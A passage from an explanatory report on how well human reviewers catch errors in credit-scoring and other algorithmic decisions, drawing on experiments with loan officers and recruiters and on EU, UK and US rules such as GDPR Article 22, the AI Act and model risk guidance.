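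"Falling asleep" also describes only part of what happened. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no system, while those with the 75% system spent ten seconds longer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an unreliable system increases effort than that a reliable one reduces it.

The main problem for recruiters with the 85% system was overriding it too often, since accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy by about ten points. Taken at face value, the figures imply that they overrode about half of the system's errors and a fifth of its correct recommendations. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the 75% system overrode about 95% of its errors. The fall from 95% to about 50% fits the theory, but 95% is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time without help, so the averages may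 be too rough for this calculation.

Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained more from the 75% accurate system than less experienced recruiters did, but less from the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking for themselves, which helps only when there are errors to find.

The closest comparison in lending is the European Commission's trust-game experiment. Participants followed the more accurate model no more readily than the less accurate one. But they also knew that the more accurate model used gender and nationality, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

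### What reviewers are paid for

If reviewers skip checks because they gain too little from them, paying for good decisions should help. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with 206 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. Outside working hours, the officers made 14,369 decisions on small-business loan applications that a large Indian lender had received in 2009. Each session had six files: four for loans repaid on time, one for a loan that had gone bad and one for an application the lender had refused. The officers did not know these proportions.

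The researchers randomly varied how they paid the officers in each session. Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for refusing a loan. A scheme with stronger incentives rewarded officers for approving loans that performed and penalised them for approving loans that defaulted. A third scheme paid them for every approval, even if the loan defaulted.

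Officers under the stronger scheme read more of each file. When reading was free, they opened about 0.4 more sections than under the baseline, on an average of about five. In sessions where each additional section cost them three rupees, they opened 0.8 to 1.2 more. They were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve the loans that had gone bad, while their overall approval rate fell by less than four points. Under the scheme that paid for every approval, the approval rate rose by about eight points.

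Pay also affected how risky the applications looked to the officers. Those paid for every approval gave the same applications better risk ratings, although the ratings did not affect their pay. Cole and colleagues suggest that people prefer not to think badly of a loan they want to approve. A reviewer with a reason to approve might therefore read the whole file and still see less risk in it than another reviewer would.

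This is good evidence that loan officers check more when their pay depends on the result. But the task remained difficult, and across the experiment officers made the correct decision in 65% of cases. Approving every file would have been correct in 67%, if the refused application counts as a bad loan. The officers had no credit model to review, because most of these borrowers had too little credit history to score. The experiment tests how hard people search a file without a model's recommendation, so it doesn't show whether they would search as hard with one.

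A bank also could not pay such a bonus until it saw which loans performed. When the researchers delayed payment by 90 days, the stronger scheme lost its effect on how many sections officers bought. Officers bought about 1.2 more sections than under the baseline when paid immediately, but about 0.5 fewer when paid after the delay.

#### A bonus for thinking independently

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, studied how pay affects people who have a machine's advice. They recruited 180 Americans online to identify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each photograph, participants saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or choose one themselves, which took longer. The researchers selected ten photographs on which people did better than the system, ten on which they did worse and ten on which the two were about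 equal.

One group earned six pence per correct answer. A second earned three pence per correct answer, plus a flat bonus of three pence if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned three pence per correct answer, plus a bonus of six pence if they had chosen the answer themselves, but only on photographs where the system's confidence was low.

| Payment | Accepted the system's answer | Correct, all photographs | Correct where people were better | Chose an answer themselves but gave the system's |
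|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 17% |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 45% |
| Targeted bonus | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 32% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the system's answer. But with the flat bonus, many took the slower route and then entered the same answer as the system. Some had no doubt reached that answer independently, but others wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. A bank that rewarded analysts for writing their own assessment could similarly get the model's assessment in different words.

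The effects on accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but the overall gain from the targeted bonus is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people could not distinguish from chance. Even the gain where people were better, about a quarter of a standard deviation, would be doubtful. The fall in reliance was more than a standard deviation, which is large enough for such a comparison to detect.

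Neither experiment shows that a bonus would make loan officers catch more of a credit model's errors, because the Indian experiment used real loan files without a model, and the photograph experiment used a machine's advice on a task that didn't involve loans. The bank would also have to know in which cases its reviewers are likely to be better than the model.

### Busy days and Friday afternoons

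Even reviewers with a financial incentive to be careful may lack time. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) examined this using records from an American credit union. The credit union's guidelines recommended refusing applicants with a credit score below 620 or debts that took up too much of their income, but loan officers could override the guidelines if they recorded why. Staff also wrote notes about their conversations with customers.

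The researchers measured soft information by the share of words in these notes that concerned matters such as the borrower's family or job, or that expressed a judgement, such as "I think". They compared the notes with the performance of 49,680 loans the credit union made between 2005 and 2008. Normally, loans with more soft information in their notes performed better. The credit union wrote off 2.2% of loans on average, and a rise of one standard deviation in soft information was associated with a fall of 0.26 percentage points in that share.

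That benefit disappeared when officers were likely to be distracted. The table shows how much worse the outcome was, for each additional standard deviation of soft information, for loans approved at those times than for loans approved at other times.

| When the officer approved the loan | Change in write-offs, percentage points | Change in defaults on any loan with the credit union, percentage points |
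|---|---|---|
| On a day when the officer wrote unusually many notes | +0.23 | +1.93 |
| After 4 pm on Friday, or on Saturday | +1.05 | +2.15 |
| Within four days of a major holiday | +0.77 | +2.32 |

Among loans approved just before or during the weekend, greater use of soft information was associated with more write-offs than using none. The study found no such effect for credit scores or debt ratios, which take less interpretation. A reviewer in a hurry may still read a number correctly but misjudge a customer's explanation of a lost job.

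Loans were not randomly assigned to busy and quiet days, so other differences could explain part of the pattern. For example, riskier applications might be more common at the end of the week. But Campbell and colleagues found no systematic difference in borrowers' credit scores or debt ratios, and no similar effect earlier on Fridays or after 4 pm on other weekdays. The officers also made more grammatical errors in their notes when the researchers expected them to be distracted. The measure of a busy day is less convincing, because a complicated loan can produce many notes.

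Of these explanations, workload has the most direct evidence from real loans. It is also consistent with the findings from the Chinese lender, where officers contributed less during their busiest hours and near holidays. But the credit union's records, too, cover only approved loans, and neither study counts how many wrong outputs tired officers missed.

### Errors that are rare and surface late

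Suppose a reviewer handles 50 files a day and 1% of the credit model's outputs are wrong. The reviewer sees one error every two days on average. If errors occur independently, about 60% of days have no errors, and a reviewer who accepts every output is right 99% of the time.

In a year of 250 working days, this reviewer sees 12,500 files, of which 125 have a wrong output. Suppose 80 of these are wrong approvals and 45 are wrong refusals, and the reviewer accepts them all. The bank never observes whether the 45 refused applicants would have repaid. If 30% of the 80 wrongly approved borrowers default, that is 24 defaults. The other 56 repay, so their approvals look correct. If 2% of another 10,000 correctly approved borrowers also default, that adds 200 defaults. Only 24 of the 224 defaults, about one in nine, then come from an error the reviewer missed.

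The reviewer also learns about these 24 cases late. If a default takes a year to appear, the reviewer has handled another 12,500 files by then and is unlikely to remember that one. The delay depends on the product. More than 90% of defaults on the Indian small-business loans came within the first five months, whereas Campbell and colleagues followed borrowers for 18 months, and mortgage borrowers can default much later.

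The lack of repayment records for refused applications affects even experiments that pay for accuracy. Cole and colleagues had no such records for the applications the Indian lender had refused, so they counted them all as bad loans when calculating officers' pay. An officer who recognised that the lender had wrongly refused someone would have been marked wrong. At the American credit union, bad loans did not reduce an officer's pay, so an officer might face no consequence for missing an error even after it came to light.

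Reviewers probably search less carefully when they seldom find errors and rarely hear about the ones they missed, but the lending studies do not test this directly. Cole and colleagues delayed the officers' pay, not the news of how each loan turned out, and Campbell and colleagues did not vary how common errors were. Faster feedback may not help. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who immediately learned each loan's true outcome made worse predictions than people who did not.

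### When following the model makes sense

A reviewer who accepts nearly everything may simply have concluded that the model is better. Holstein and colleagues give a formula for when this is the rational choice. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the machine's answer is right and *P*(H) the chance that the person's own answer would be. Let λ be the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. The person does best to accept the machine's answer if

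*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β).

If the model is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 90%, the reviewer should accept the model's answer even if checking takes no effort. But a reviewer who is more accurate than the model may also have no reason to check. Suppose the reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the model 85%, checking takes effort the reviewer values at €5, and a right decision is worth €50 more to the reviewer than a wrong one, in pay and reputation. Checking gains the reviewer an average of 5% of €50, or €2.50, which is less than the value of the effort. If a right decision is worth €2,000 more to the bank than a wrong one, the same check gains the bank an average of €100.

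The formula assumes that the reviewer either accepts the model's answer or ignores it. In practice, a reviewer can combine the model's answer with their own judgment, or look only for things the model could not have known, such as the German couple's severance pay. Following the model on most files and checking a few carefully may then be better than doing either on every file.

A bank cannot distinguish sensible reliance on the model from neglect by counting missed errors, because reviewers miss errors in both cases. It would have to look at which errors they miss and when.

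| Comparison | If reviewers rely on the model sensibly | If they neglect to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a payslip would reveal, and errors no document would reveal | They catch most of the first kind | They miss many of both |
| Applicants for whom the model is often wrong, and those for whom it is seldom wrong | They check the first group more | They check both about equally |
| Decisions that matter a lot to the reviewer, and those that matter little | They check more when more is at stake | The stakes make little difference |
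| Similar files on a quiet morning and late on Friday | They catch about the same share | They catch fewer on Friday |

To make these comparisons, the bank needs files with known errors, including some that it has planted. It also needs to know how accurate its reviewers are without the model, which it could measure by hiding the model's output on a random sample of files. Records of which documents reviewers open and how long they take would help the bank estimate how much effort checking takes, although the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can look at something without paying attention to it.

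The existing evidence is mixed on whether reviewers deliberately save effort or fail to notice a problem. The Indian loan officers read more when reading paid better, and the recruiters spent longer on résumés when they knew that the system was often wrong. Both groups behaved as if they were weighing the benefits of checking against the effort. The credit union's officers seem more likely to have failed to notice a problem. On busy days and before weekends, they interpreted soft information less well but gave it about as much weight as usual when setting interest rates and making exceptions. Officers who were deliberately saving effort would probably have relied more on the credit score.

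## What the rules require of human reviewers

Banks choose how to train and pay their reviewers, but the law often influences whether they have any. Most rules that affect lending come closer to requiring a reviewer with certain powers than to requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors. Some bank capital rules go partway towards requiring such evidence.

### Automated refusals and the SCHUFA ruling

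Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Applicants must then be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

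The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for banks to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each of the model's refusals, which the word "solely" seems to allow. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman whom a lender had refused credit after receiving negative information from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

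The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer whose score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description and did not investigate banks' practices itself. The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how Schufa calculates it. Schufa therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce scores that lenders use in this way.

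The ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, so it does not directly settle how to treat a bank's own rating. But a German bank would struggle to argue that its loan officers make the decision if they have, in effect, no discretion over a red light.

The test depends on how much influence the score has, not on whether anyone catches wrong scores. A lender whose staff overrode 45% of scores at random could plausibly argue that it did not draw strongly on them, but it would make far worse decisions than one whose staff followed nearly every score and corrected a few obvious mistakes.

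Where a national law authorises automated decisions under Article 22, the CJEU requires safeguards that include appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. These duties apply to the system as a whole, so a company might meet them by improving its data without testing its reviewers.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. A draft compromise between member states dropped them, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a digital rights group that had opposed the changes. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the European Parliament was still working on the data protection proposal in May 2026.

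The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act allows automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must still tell applicants about automated decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Review by an employee who confirms every refusal without reading the file would presumably not count as meaningful. Careful reading of every file probably would, even if the employee missed most wrong scores, because the Act does not define "meaningful" by the number of errors a person finds.

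### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Digital Policy Alert lists the amendment as in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

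Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard or reverse it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act does not name any other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion.

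The legislative history does little to explain the choice of automation bias, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis suggests why the duty goes no further than awareness. The Act follows European product safety law, which concentrates on the company that makes a product. That company controls the screen and the instructions, but not the reviewers' workload, training, tiredness or accountability for their decisions, all of which affect automation bias. A software company can therefore make sure that a bank's loan officer receives a warning, but it cannot guarantee that the officer will check carefully.

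The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls most of the other causes. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still share the duty to raise awareness of it, as far as they control the causes. This division of duties matters less for a bank that builds its own credit model, because the bank is both provider and deployer.

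Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell users that automation bias exists. They argue that this would not be enough because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. A provider would therefore have to check that its measures work. The evidence on warnings is mixed. In Skitka's simulated flights, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer false instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

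Even under this stricter reading, a breach would be hard to prove. One missed error does not establish automation bias, because the reviewer may have made the same mistake independently. Researchers usually need many decisions to detect a bias, and repeating a bank's review process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what reviewers had learned about automation bias, or check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention. The circuit-board experiment suggests, however, that these times may not reveal much.

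People may disagree about which decision is correct. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider treats a system as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. An employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The person overseeing the system might still consider the process fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Some errors in lending, such as a mistyped income, are easier to judge.

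Because the Act names only automation bias, it may also encourage too much overriding. A provider could protect itself by displaying doubts about its system's output, leaving the bank and its applicants to bear the consequences of unnecessary overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one could read Article 14 as a choice to tolerate human errors as long as they do not shift power to AI systems. That choice may be defensible, but it would not have helped the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study, who followed even the fair model too little.

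### American guidance and "effective challenge"

American guidance has concentrated on the second line. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing the risk of errors and misuse in models. Banks usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with new guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

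The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and get appropriate changes made. They need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Wells Fargo's 2013 review of its fee formula was not an effective challenge by this definition, because it did not lead to a working fix.

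The two versions differ in how much evidence they expect, as a comparison with the text published by the OCC (2011) shows.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Banks should analyse the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Validators' influence | A pattern of models changed after validation can demonstrate it | Necessary, but no example of how to demonstrate it |
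| Validators' incentives | Banks can tie pay and performance reviews to the quality of validation | Banks benefit from clear accountability, including for conflicting incentives |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |

A record of models changed after validation is some evidence that validators find faults, but it does not show what share of the faults they find. A validator who finds 8 of 10 faults could prompt as many changes as one who finds 8 of 40.

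The OCC treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as signs that the bank might need to revise or rebuild the model. By tracking overrides, a bank could also learn something about its reviewers, but not how many errors they miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the bank could learn at best that 30 of the 120 overrides were right. To find the 70 missed errors, it would also have to examine the 880 outputs that the reviewer accepted.

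The agencies withdrew several related documents at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which required bank management to review "the performance of overrides". Examiners in the 1990s were concerned about excessive overrides at some banks. The FDIC repeats the expectation about tracking overrides almost word for word in its examiners' manual.

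The 2026 guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces material such as text, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use both. They also excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The rules that turn a German applicant's score into a traffic light might therefore fall outside guidance like this, even if the score came from a statistical model. A fee formula on its own could also fall outside it, though a larger model that contained the formula probably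 would not.

### Capital rules that require override records

Some rules on how much capital a bank must hold require more evidence about overrides. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-5.8.39* requires banks to identify who approves overrides of model-based ratings and to track the performance of overrides separately. It also requires them to monitor changes to the model's inputs. Such monitoring could have exposed the loan officers who reduced customers' recorded debts until their applications passed.

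Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets a similar requirement for banks that use their own rating models to calculate capital. They must analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, including the results of each person responsible for overrides.

A bank that follows these rules has some evidence of whether its reviewers' overrides are sound. But if a reviewer never overrides a rating, the bank has nothing to analyse, even if that reviewer accepts many wrong ratings.

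### The European Banking Authority's meetings in 2026

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the EU, has been meeting national authorities in 2026 to ensure that bank staff adequately oversee AI. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, described this work and said that people should check the results of AI credit assessments at numerous points in the process, not just at the end.

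The European Banking Authority (EBA) wants national supervisors to have plans for reducing the risks of AI. It also wants bankers to be able to explain to customers and regulators how an AI system reached its result. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the EBA, told Insurance Journal that banks can already automate much of their fraud detection and identity checking, but should keep a minimum of human oversight.

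These are expectations, and neither official gave figures on how often staff correct an AI system. More checkpoints could help if reviewers have different information or expertise, but would help less if they can see that a colleague has already approved the result.

Banks may also have fewer people to do the checking. HSBC, the UK's largest lender, is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, assuming AI will help it shrink its middle and back offices. If the remaining reviewers each have more cases, they could face the same time pressure as the American credit union's loan officers on busy days.

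### Whether oversight rules legitimise faulty systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that requiring a human reviewer can be worse than not requiring one. Green, who also co-authored the Lending Club experiment, examined 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of risk assessment, one of them the Allegheny County child-welfare tool. His subject is government, but he notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

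He argues that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's errors and biases, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. Having a human reviewer then makes a faulty system seem acceptable. Washington State, for example, allows government agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. If the reviewer cannot catch the system's errors, this requirement removes an objection to the system even though the danger remains. The agency and the software company can also blame the reviewer for missing a mistake.

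The evidence from lending and child welfare partly supports the first step. Allegheny County's child welfare staff failed to override most mistaken flags, though they overrode them more often than correct ones. Second approvals of mortgages greatly reduced defaults, but not necessarily model errors. These results suggest that reviewers can catch some model errors, but not reliably.

The second step depends on how institutions respond. A company may keep a faulty model it would otherwise have fixed or abandoned, because a reviewer seems to make it safe. If the company would have used the model anyway, it may make fewer mistakes with a reviewer than without one. Counting a reviewer's errors does not show which case is more common.

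Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed a democratic review. In his view, the agency should not use the algorithm without enough evidence that the oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.

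One reply is that a reviewer also serves people who want to appeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Half of those 100 appeal, but only 5% of the other 900 do. The reviewer then receives 95 appeals, 50 of them justified. With the earlier catch rate of 30% and false override rate of 10%, the reviewer would correct 15 wrong refusals and reverse four or five correct ones. The same reviewer would do harm by examining all 1,000, as in the earlier example.

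Appeals are less useful if applicants don't know why a lender refused them. The woman in the Schufa case had her score and a general description of the method, but not the weights she would have needed to check the score. Appeals also do nothing about wrong approvals.

Defenders of review also point to unusual cases. Green acknowledges that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to circumstances their designers did not foresee, and that many people believe a decision should respond to the individual's situation. A reviewer who rarely noticed errors in ordinary scores might still help the German couple with the severance pay. But the reviewer would have to be able to learn of the unusual fact and have the authority to act on it, and a loan officer facing a red light may not have that authority.

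Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, since an applicant may reasonably want someone at the bank to explain and answer for a refusal. Green's concern about blame applies here, because that person may be a junior employee with no power to change the model. A bank could avoid this by also holding the managers who chose the model responsible for its errors.

Finally, a reviewer can be useful without catching every error. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer overrides ten, eight of them correctly, the reviewer catches only 8% of the errors but still leaves the bank with six fewer mistakes than the model alone would make. Another reviewer who catches the same eight errors but also overrides 50 correct outputs leaves the bank with 42 more mistakes than the model alone. Either reviewer would satisfy a rule that requires only a reviewer, but the evidence Green asks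 for could show the difference between them.
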